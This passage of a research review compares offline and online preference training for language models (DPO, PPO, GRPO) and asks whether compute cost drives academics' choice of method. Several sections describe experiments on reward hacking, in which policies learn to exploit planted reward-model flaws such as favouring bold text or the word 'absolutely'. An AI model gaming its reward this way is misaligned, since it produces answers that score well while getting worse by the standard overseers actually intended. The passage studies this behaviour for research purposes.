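Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods at equal KL divergence, although online runs take much more computing time. Their results therefore do not show which method would do better if a university lab gave each one the same four GPUs for a week.

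Two other studies from 2024, both summarised by Shi and colleagues, compared DPO with PPO itself, using models from the Llama and Tulu 2 families. Xu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it used large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly changing reference model. Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. PPO's advantage therefore depended on careful tuning and a good reward model, both of which a small laboratory may lack.

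### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, compared the results of offline and online training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and separately on real chatbot prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring the responses. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers.

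| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
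| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of online DPO's improvement on each of these tests. Its answers came from the starting model, a choice supported by Tang and colleagues' results, so this was not a weak version of offline training. GRPO and online DPO performed about equally well, so the choice of algorithm mattered less than the source of the answers.

The semi-online runs recovered nearly all of the difference in mathematics, even with a refresh only every 100 updates. On chat prompts, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable, probably because the policy went through all 1,000 training prompts in just 32 updates. With a refresh every 10 updates, the policy did almost as well as online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard. A researcher would have to find a safe refresh interval for each task.

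Semi-online training also makes the answers easier to produce. At an interval of 100, a laboratory can generate the answers for 100 updates in one job, save them to a file and train on them in a second job. A run of 1,500 updates takes 15 such rounds. The inference engine and the optimizer data never have to share GPU memory, and the researcher needs no software to link generation with training. Generation can also run on cheap machines with slow networks, or in short jobs on a busy cluster.

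An offline method also wastes less time waiting for long answers. Kim and colleagues tracked a batch in which a few long answers took up most of the generation time. A hundred batches like it would take almost three and a half hours if run one after another, but probably less than an hour if answers from later batches could fill the idle capacity.

DPO has a further advantage over GRPO because it trains on only two answers per prompt instead of the whole group. Semi-online DPO therefore removes most of the engineering problem and some of the memory problem for a laboratory that wants the quality of online training, but generating the answers still takes time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs for most of their runs, so someone still has to show that the method works as well with LoRA on four smaller cards.

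### When the reward model makes the difference

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent the ideal distribution of answers. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens when it cannot, or when the reward model cannot represent the true reward. One of their examples has three possible answers. A and B are equally good, with a reward of 1, and C is bad, with a reward of 0. With simple numbers filled in, the policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$:

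$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(B) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(C) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$$

The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third. This policy can avoid C only by choosing one good answer over the other.

RLHF learns the rewards first and then looks for the best policy available. At $\theta = 4$, the policy gives A about 98% of the time and C less than 2%. With $\beta = 0.1$, this policy scores 0.88 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.67 for the reference model.

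DPO never makes this choice. Labellers prefer A to B half of the time, and prefer either one to C about 73% of the time. Raising $\theta$ brings the policy closer to the labellers' preference for A over C, but moves it further from their preference for B over C and from the tie between A and B. The best overall fit is $\theta = 0$, so DPO leaves the probability of the bad answer, C, at one third, however many comparisons it is trained on.

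Shi and colleagues prove that sampling new answers during training does not solve this problem, even with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO behave like RLHF. The loss in this example comes from giving up the separate reward model, not from training offline. A laboratory that replaces PPO with online DPO to save memory could therefore lose as much as one that trains fully offline.

The result reverses if the reward model is limited instead. Suppose it must score C as the average of A and B. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score, and RLHF learns nothing, while DPO with an unrestricted policy would learn to avoid C. If the reward model and the policy have matching limits, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

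A separate reward model can also make better use of limited data. People's preferences may depend on only a few features of an answer, say $k$ out of $d$. Shi and colleagues construct such a task with two-token answers. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because its policy has to learn how each token affects the rewards of all the answers that could follow it, which is more complicated than the reward itself. The example is artificial, and the better rate requires a method that is slow to compute, while a faster method has a weaker guarantee.

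Small experiments with GPT-2 agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, but DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model instead.

Limited computing power has been cited as one reason a policy may be too restricted. If so, a laboratory with little computing power but a good reward model would stand to lose the most from using DPO. But LoRA matched full training in several reinforcement learning experiments, so a small adapter may not restrict the policy enough to matter.

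Not all of DPO's weaknesses come from working offline. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO's, cannot improve a policy where the reference model is poor without making it worse where the reference model is already ideal. They propose a different loss to fix this, and it also works offline. PPO would not avoid the problem, because the RLHF objective has the same ideal solution as DPO. That solution raises the probability of high-reward answers on every prompt, including those where the reference model already had the right balance.

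### New domains and research agents

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) conclude in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* that offline methods are "highly brittle under domain shift". They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. The table shows how often a language model preferred Llama's summaries to human-written ones.

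| Training on Reddit posts | Reddit posts | News articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Offline DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues base their conclusion on the last column, but the three preference methods did almost equally well on news articles. DPO's drop is large because it did so much better on Reddit posts. When they included news articles in the supervised stage, DPO won 68.5% of comparisons on news, ahead of GRPO with 60.7% and PPO with 58.1%. So for summaries, offline training lost nothing in the new domain.

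The PPO run also left the model worse on Reddit posts than it was before PPO, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's instability. An online method can easily do worse than DPO if training goes badly. The reward model may matter as well. Lanchantin and colleagues used a strong existing one for their chat experiment, while Karouzos and colleagues trained theirs on preferences about Reddit summaries. Under Shi and colleagues' theory, a weaker reward model would favour DPO.

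Offline training did lose variety. Karouzos and colleagues also trained on pairs in which a larger model had written the preferred answer, and sampled 16 summaries of each article. On their measure of variety in meaning, where zero means that all 16 are the same, PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25, while the offline preference methods scored only 0.07–0.08. About 10% of summaries from models trained on these pairs followed one template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written ones. The judge did not penalise this, so win rates alone would not have revealed it.

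Online training is especially expensive for research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and the search fees came to about $350. They estimate that the fees for two published agents exceeded $2,900 and $4,300. They trained their own agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline, first on 33,000 recorded search sessions and then on 21,000 preference pairs.

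OffSeeker scored higher than WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained partly online, on three of six benchmarks and lower on the other three. This shows that an offline agent can be competitive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of online training, because the two agents learned from different data. Zhou and colleagues also list scores for other agents before and after online training, which is a better test. A 30-billion-parameter version of WebSailor improved from 66.0 to 74.1 on the GAIA benchmark and from 24.4 to 35.3 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The 9-billion-parameter DeepDive improved only from 5.6 to 6.3 on BrowseComp. Offline DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points to OffSeeker's scores, depending on the benchmark.

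Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search fees at zero because they count only fees during training. Their questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls to answer. If all of these were searches, recording 33,000 sessions would have cost about $370 at their assumed price of $1 per thousand, as much as their GRPO test. The saving comes from their release of the sessions, which other laboratories can train on instead of paying for new searches, as they would for every online run.

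### Failures that grow through repeated sampling

Some alignment researchers study reward over-optimization, not the quality of the final model. In over-optimization, a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model is supposed to represent. Online training can produce this failure through a feedback loop.

Suppose a reward model gives a small bonus to answers with bold text, and the starting policy uses bold in 2% of its answers. If a researcher samples five answers to each prompt, about 90% of prompts get no bold answer, so their pairs provide no information about bold text. For the other prompts, the bold answer tends to win, and the policy starts to use bold more often. Offline training keeps reusing these pairs, while online training samples new answers from the updated policy. Once that policy uses bold in 20% of its answers,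 about two thirds of prompts get both bold and plain answers, and their pairs can push the policy further toward bold.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*From Lists to Emojis*, 2024) tested how formatting biases spread from preference data to reward models. They took a dataset of about 72,000 preference pairs, removed the formatting they wanted to study, and added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in having bold text or a list. When the bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, a reward model trained on it preferred the bold version of an answer 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

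They then trained policies based on Llama 3 8B with a reward model biased toward both bold text and lists. Offline DPO trained on 60,000 prompts at once, using answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and generated new answers for each round. Both methods queried the reward model the same number of times. After one round, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline policy after all 60,000 prompts, and later rounds made it more biased. PPO also produced more bias than offline DPO.

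Fresh answers may not be the only cause of the format bias, because Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reference model after each round of iterative DPO, which removes much of the penalty for drifting. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, a bonus of $b$ for bold text multiplies the odds of a bold answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 20, which raises the share of bold answers from 2% to 29%. If that policy becomes the new reference model, the factor applies again, and the share reaches 89% after two rounds and 99% after three. PPO also started with a weaker penalty, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO. The experiment shows that common online recipes amplify format bias, but it does not separate the effect of fresh answers from that of a weaker penalty.

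Offline methods also over-optimize, so researchers can study one form of over-optimization with less compute than online training requires. Tang and colleagues found that as KL divergence increased, the quality of answers from both online and offline policies first rose and then fell. At equal divergence, the online policies usually gave better answers.

Offline and online methods fail in different ways. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset fell during training, and it fell most in offline training. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If the policy halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to an eighth, the loss improves exactly as much as if it had doubled the first and halved the second. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly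 ones that nobody has judged. Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO can favour answers unlike its training data fits this account. An online policy, by contrast, moves toward answers that the reward model has scored too highly. An offline experiment cannot show which of a reward model's mistakes an online policy would exploit, or in what order.

Changes in the policy can also go unnoticed during offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's next-token choices are. In their mathematics experiments, entropy fell sharply in every kind of training except offline DPO. But they measured it on the training answers, which in the offline run came from the starting model, so this measurement could not have detected a fall. To see such changes, a researcher training offline has to sample from saved copies of the policy, which brings back some of the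 computation needed for generation.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw other side effects in their online runs. With the chat reward model, answers generally got longer during training. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A company that trains its models online would want to know why these effects happen and how to prevent them, and academics can only help if they can reproduce them.

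### What a fixed set of answers can show

Many alignment questions need no online training, and some need no training of a policy at all:

| Research question | Cheapest adequate experiment |
|---|---|
| Does a reward model favour bold text or long answers? | Score pairs of answers that differ only in that feature |
| Which preference data or offline loss produces a better model? | Offline DPO |
| Can answers that the starting model already gives fool the reward model? | Sample many answers from the frozen model and keep the highest-scoring |
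| Does a bias grow as a policy trains on its own answers? | Semi-online DPO for a few rounds |
| When does a policy discover a new way to exploit its reward? | Online training, with frequent measurements |
| Does a change to PPO or GRPO prevent reward hacking? | Online training with that algorithm |

Zhang and colleagues needed only 200 pairs per feature to measure the biases of existing reward models. A lab with one GPU can do this, and the results are useful to anyone who plans to train against those models.

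Sampling many answers from the frozen starting model can reveal some of the mistakes that a policy would exploit, but only those that show up in the starting model's answers. If the model uses a particular trick in one answer out of 10,000, a researcher who samples 64 answers per prompt will see it on about 0.6% of prompts. Online training could make the trick common within a few hundred updates, and could then lead the policy to variations that the starting model would almost never produce.

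Zhang and colleagues saw format bias grow within three rounds, so a semi-online experiment can be a good compromise. It is less suited to finding exactly when a behaviour appears, because the policy trains on old answers for most of each round. An experiment with DPO also cannot show how PPO's value model or its limit on updates affects reward hacking.

Groups that can afford online runs could help by publishing all the answers from each run in their original order. Tang and colleagues' replay shows that another laboratory could then repeat the run without generating any answers, and examine the policy at any point during training. The laboratory could not change the reward model or the learning rate, though, because the policy would then have generated different answers.

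## Whether cost steers academics toward offline methods

The fifth premise of the cost argument, that academics choose offline methods because they lack hardware, is only partly true. Cost keeps some academics away from online preference training, but the evidence that it is the main reason is weak. Researchers who mention cost usually also mention another drawback of online training, and people at companies give the same reasons. When many researchers took up online training in 2025, they mostly used it for mathematics, code and web search, even though training on human preferences would have needed only slightly more memory.

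### What the premise claims

The claim that cost steers academics toward offline methods implies that the same researchers would run more online studies if computing were cheaper and nothing else changed. Nobody has observed that situation. Suppose ten academic groups train models on preferences and eight of them work offline. If free GPUs would move three of the eight to online training, cost explains why those three work offline, and something else explains the other five. Online training could be expensive and most academics could work offline even if free GPUs would move nobody, so those two facts are not enough to establish that cost is the reason.

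Cost may lead a group to keep its question but answer it with a cheaper method, and its paper may say so. Cost may also lead the group to pick a question that suits the cheaper method, or to drop the idea, and neither decision is likely to appear in print. The reasons given in papers therefore miss part of the effect of cost. They can also exaggerate it, since "too expensive" is an easy explanation for not running an experiment that the group never seriously planned.

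Besides the reasons researchers give, it would help to have a count of papers by method and affiliation, and a record of what researchers did once online training needed less compute and memory.

### The reasons researchers give

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), of Colorado State University, give the clearest account of such a decision in *Flout at Your Own Risk*. In the game they studied, three language models, the Directors, each see one side of a Lego structure and tell another model where to put the blocks. They trained Directors of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 6,201 preference pairs, using two related offline methods, DPO and IPO. They write that an online method such as PPO would have needed new games throughout training, and that the computing and other costs made this infeasible.

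Playing the games was the expensive part, because the Builder was a commercial model that charges for every call. The researchers had collected their preference data from 200 games of 20 turns each. An online run with 32 games per update and 100 updates would need 3,200 games, and covering all six combinations of prompts and tools that they tested would need 19,200. GPU memory was probably not the obstacle, since they used LoRA, and PPO with LoRA can hold four models of about that size in roughly 20 GB if the models share their weights. Cheaper GPUs would have helped only if the researchers had also switched to a Builder they could run themselves.

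VanderHoeven and colleagues also had a scientific reason to stay offline. Online methods need a reward, and the obvious one here, progress on the structure, is visible only at the end of a turn, after several Directors have spoken. It is therefore weak evidence of which message helped, whereas their preference pairs compare the messages directly. Even with unlimited compute, they would have needed a better reward before online training made sense.

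Most papers mention cost briefly, in a list of PPO's faults. Typical examples are *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give similar reasons for DPO's popularity in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, a comparison of public preference datasets.

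| Work | Cost of online training | Other reasons for working offline |
|---|---|---|
| VanderHoeven and colleagues | new games throughout training | no suitable reward, more detailed signal from pairs |
| *Alignment-Aware Decoding* | many answers to generate | instability, reward hacking |
| *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* | PPO's computing overhead | instability |
| *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* | training a value model | instability, belief that PPO gives worse results |
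| Djuhera and colleagues | reward model and generation | simplicity |

Apart from the first row, the table contains general remarks about the methods. Someone who had never considered PPO could have written them, so they are weak evidence of how anyone made a decision. The claim that PPO gives worse results is also doubtful. It goes back to the original DPO paper, and the two 2024 comparisons described earlier found that well-tuned PPO could beat DPO. A researcher who believes the older result has no reason to run PPO, however little compute it needs.

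Researchers with access to a large company's machines give the same reasons. The dataset comparison has six authors, four of whom work at IBM. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which has three authors from Alibaba, also attributes DPO's rise to lower computing costs and greater stability. Complaining about the cost of PPO is therefore not a sign that a researcher is short of GPUs.

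Cost and instability are hard to separate because an unstable method needs more runs. If a PPO run takes 30 GPU-hours, trying 20 combinations of settings takes 600 GPU-hours, which is more than six days on four GPUs but less than eight hours on 80. A well-equipped group can treat instability as a nuisance, while a small one may use up its whole allocation on tuning. Some complaints about instability are therefore complaints about cost, although researchers with more GPUs still have to find bugs in the reward code and work out why a run collapsed.

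### Counting papers by method and affiliation

There seems to be no published count of how many academic and industrial papers use DPO, PPO and GRPO. Such a count would show whether academics rely on offline methods more than companies do. It would be harder to make than it sounds, because many papers mention PPO only to explain why they avoid it, and "DPO" can refer to online or offline training.

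A paper's algorithm or terminology can be misleading about whether its training was online. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of choosing preference pairs for DPO, but it runs DPO online, so a count by algorithm would wrongly list it as offline. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, call their DPO runs on-policy, but they sampled all the answers from the initial model before DPO started, so these runs were offline. An accurate count would require reading the methods section of every paper, and often the appendix.

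Even an accurate count of papers using each method would not isolate the effect of cost. If, for example, 70% of academic papers on preference training used offline methods and 40% of company papers did, cost could explain the difference. But companies also study larger models and different topics, and they may publish only some of their work.

Grants of computing time would allow a better test. The first open call of the American NAIRR pilot, for example, turned away most applicants. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off probably had similar skills and plans. If those just above it later published more online studies than those just below, that would be good evidence that cost affects the choice of method. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

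### Simplicity, public data and reward models

Besides limited compute and memory, the most obvious reason academics might choose DPO is its simplicity. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as trading robustness for simplicity, and notes that PPO can be sensitive to its settings. If simplicity is the reason, groups with plenty of hardware should use DPO too.

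Some of them did use DPO or similar methods. The Allen Institute for AI released the preference data for its Tulu 3 models as a DPO dataset, and Meta used what Bhaskar and colleagues call iterative preference optimization for the chat versions of Llama 3.1. This supports the simplicity explanation less than it seems to, because companies also train much larger models, which gives even Meta a reason to save memory. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At 36 bytes per parameter for PPO and 18 for offline DPO, it would need at least 183 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each for PPO and 92 for DPO. Iterative training is also usually closer to semi-online than to offline training.

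Public data is another attraction of offline methods. Djuhera and colleagues compared five open datasets of preference pairs, which any student can download and use for offline DPO the same day. The best of them raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0. In four of the five datasets, a separate reward model's scores matched the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs. But the data is free and needs no new human labels, and it would be just as convenient if GPUs cost nothing.

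Online training needs only prompts, but it also needs something to score the answers, and for a long time researchers had less to choose from. Bhaskar and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real chatbot users and changed only the reward model. In half of the runs, the policy wrote out its reasoning before it answered. The table shows the average of three chat benchmarks:

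| Reward model | Answers without reasoning | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Skywork, first version | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Skywork, second version | 33.1 | 39.0 |

All three reward models are free to download and built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, so the runs needed about the same memory. Training with ArmoRM, a popular choice in alignment research, barely improved the scores, while training with either Skywork model improved them greatly. A laboratory that used ArmoRM could reasonably have concluded that online training was not worth the trouble, however many GPUs it had. These results come from one policy and one set of prompts, but they suggest that better public reward models could help online preference research as much as cheaper computing.

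### What happened when online training needed fewer models

The arrival of GRPO allows a rough before-and-after test of whether memory requirements kept academics on offline methods. GRPO needs only slightly more memory than offline DPO, even with a reward model, so if memory was the obstacle, academics should have moved to online preference training once GRPO became available.

The timing does not fit this prediction very well. DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024, and by the middle of that year researchers also had RLOO, ReMax and other methods that Liu and colleagues list as working without a value model. But GRPO became widespread only after January 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. More people seem to have adopted GRPO because of R1's impressive results than because it saves memory.

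*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Huawei, covers agents that answer hard questions by searching and using tools. One of its tables lists 15 projects, most from the months after R1. Twelve used GRPO or a variant and five used PPO, including two that tried both. At least ten trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, a size that many academics can manage with LoRA. The table covers only reinforcement learning and mixes university and company projects, so it cannot show how many academics stayed offline.

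These projects mostly rewarded correct final answers, often with a bonus for following the required format. Few involved human preferences, and the same is true more widely. Bhaskar and colleagues write that training with verifiable rewards "remains largely confined to formal settings", and most of the small 2026 alignment studies described earlier scored answers with a program or a general-purpose judge.

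Compute and memory requirements do not explain this pattern well. Adding a reward model to GRPO takes little extra memory, whereas long reasoning makes generation take much more compute. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning run described earlier took about 20 times as many GPU-hours as a short-answer PPO run by Singhal and colleagues, even though it used faster GPUs. Many researchers who had avoided online RLHF thus took up a kind of online training that used more GPU time.

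Academics who used online methods despite the compute required had good reasons. Accuracy on mathematics problems is easy to measure, and a checking program needs no training and is harder to fool than a reward model. Li and colleagues argue that DPO is also unsuitable for search agents. It compares fixed pieces of text, so an agent never practises what to do when a search returns junk or a website blocks it. Someone who wants a chatbot to sound more helpful needs less of that practice and may find offline DPO good enough.

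GRPO's spread is still compatible with cost having a smaller influence on academics' choice of methods. A group with four GPUs and plenty of time can run a long job that fits in memory, but not a short one that doesn't, so GRPO's lower memory use may have let some groups train online even though total GPU time rose. Free software for online training and the small models available as starting points also improved in the same period, so GRPO's rise cannot show how much any one change contributed.

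*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how researchers can end up using verifiable rewards for reasons other than cost. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, studied online training with A100 and L40S GPUs. They left out conversations with people because the course of a conversation depends on the other person's replies, which makes precise analysis difficult. Hardware still had some influence, since they mention adapting their code to resource limitations.

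### An academic group that trained online on preferences

Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Alberta, provide the clearest evidence that academics can do online preference training. They did 40 training runs on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using PPO, GRPO and DPO. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences, and the prompts were everyday requests instead of mathematics problems.

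Online training was worth the extra compute. On one chat benchmark, which scores answers from −100 to 100 against those of a Gemini model, PPO without reasoning improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 26 points over supervised fine-tuning, while DPO on the initial model's answers improved it by 9.

A typical laboratory would have had trouble doing the same. One GRPO run made 120 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 61,440 answers of up to 4,096 tokens. That maximum length is about twice what four typical academic GPUs can handle comfortably, and the study needed dozens of runs. A well-equipped university group chose online training for ordinary chat, which gives some support to the cost argument, since others might choose it too if they had the same machines. But this group could simply have had an unusual interest in the question.

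### Cheap methods and narrower questions

A shortage of computing power can be good for a field if it leads people to find ways to get the same result with fewer resources. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO could "democratize alignment research" by making preference training efficient. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs in five datasets and removed the poor and redundant ones. The resulting mixture is 30% smaller than the best single dataset and does better on key benchmarks. ZeroSearch, one of the projects in Li and colleagues' survey, trains search agents with a language model that imitates a search engine, which cuts search fees by orders of magnitude.

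Companies with plenty of GPUs by academic standards also develop such methods. GRPO came from DeepSeek, and ZeRO and LoRA came from Microsoft. A company that spends millions on training has a strong incentive to make it cheaper. Academics would probably still get efficient methods if they had more hardware, so the benefits of scarcity are a poor argument for leaving the shortage in place.

Scarcity also limits what researchers can find out. VanderHoeven and colleagues chose to study how offline training affects their game rather than train the best possible Director. In a sample of ten games, DPO raised the accuracy of one Director's instructions from 57% to 88%, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. But its effect on how much of the structure the models completed was fragile, and the researchers conclude that offline methods are not sufficient for this task. They leave PPO and GRPO to future work,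 so their study does not test whether a Director would learn to give better instructions by playing the game and seeing what the Builder does.

Computing costs restrict research even on offline methods. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the scarcity of systematic comparisons between preference datasets to these costs and to a lack of detailed annotations. Comparing five datasets on eight models takes 40 training runs, so the cost adds up even if each run is cheap.

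Relying on offline methods most limits research on how failures develop. Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw into their reward by giving a bonus of half a standard deviation to any answer containing the word "absolutely". They then counted how often the policy used the word during GRPO training.

| Training step | Answers without reasoning | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
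| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both policies learned the trick, but the one that reasoned first learned it much sooner. A fixed set of answers could not have shown this difference. If the set had eight answers per prompt from the starting policy without reasoning, about 22% of prompts would have at least one answer containing the word. An offline run could therefore learn to favour the word, but it would not show how the policy's own answers sped up learning as use of the word rose from 3% at step 40 to 95% at step 100.

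Some experiments of this kind can be much smaller. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a single film quotation and measured how the reward affected learning. Before training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the quotation about 0.5% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10%, and a reward with partial credit for similar text raised it to nearly 50%. They point out that such precise analysis would be impossible in full-scale training, so the small scale was an advantage for them.

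An alignment researcher with two or four GPUs could combine these approaches by planting a known flaw in a reward model and training a small policy on short answers. Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs were about this size, and each took less than a day on two GPUs. Such an experiment would let the researcher study online preference training without waiting for a grant, though it would not show how a large reasoning model exploits its reward.
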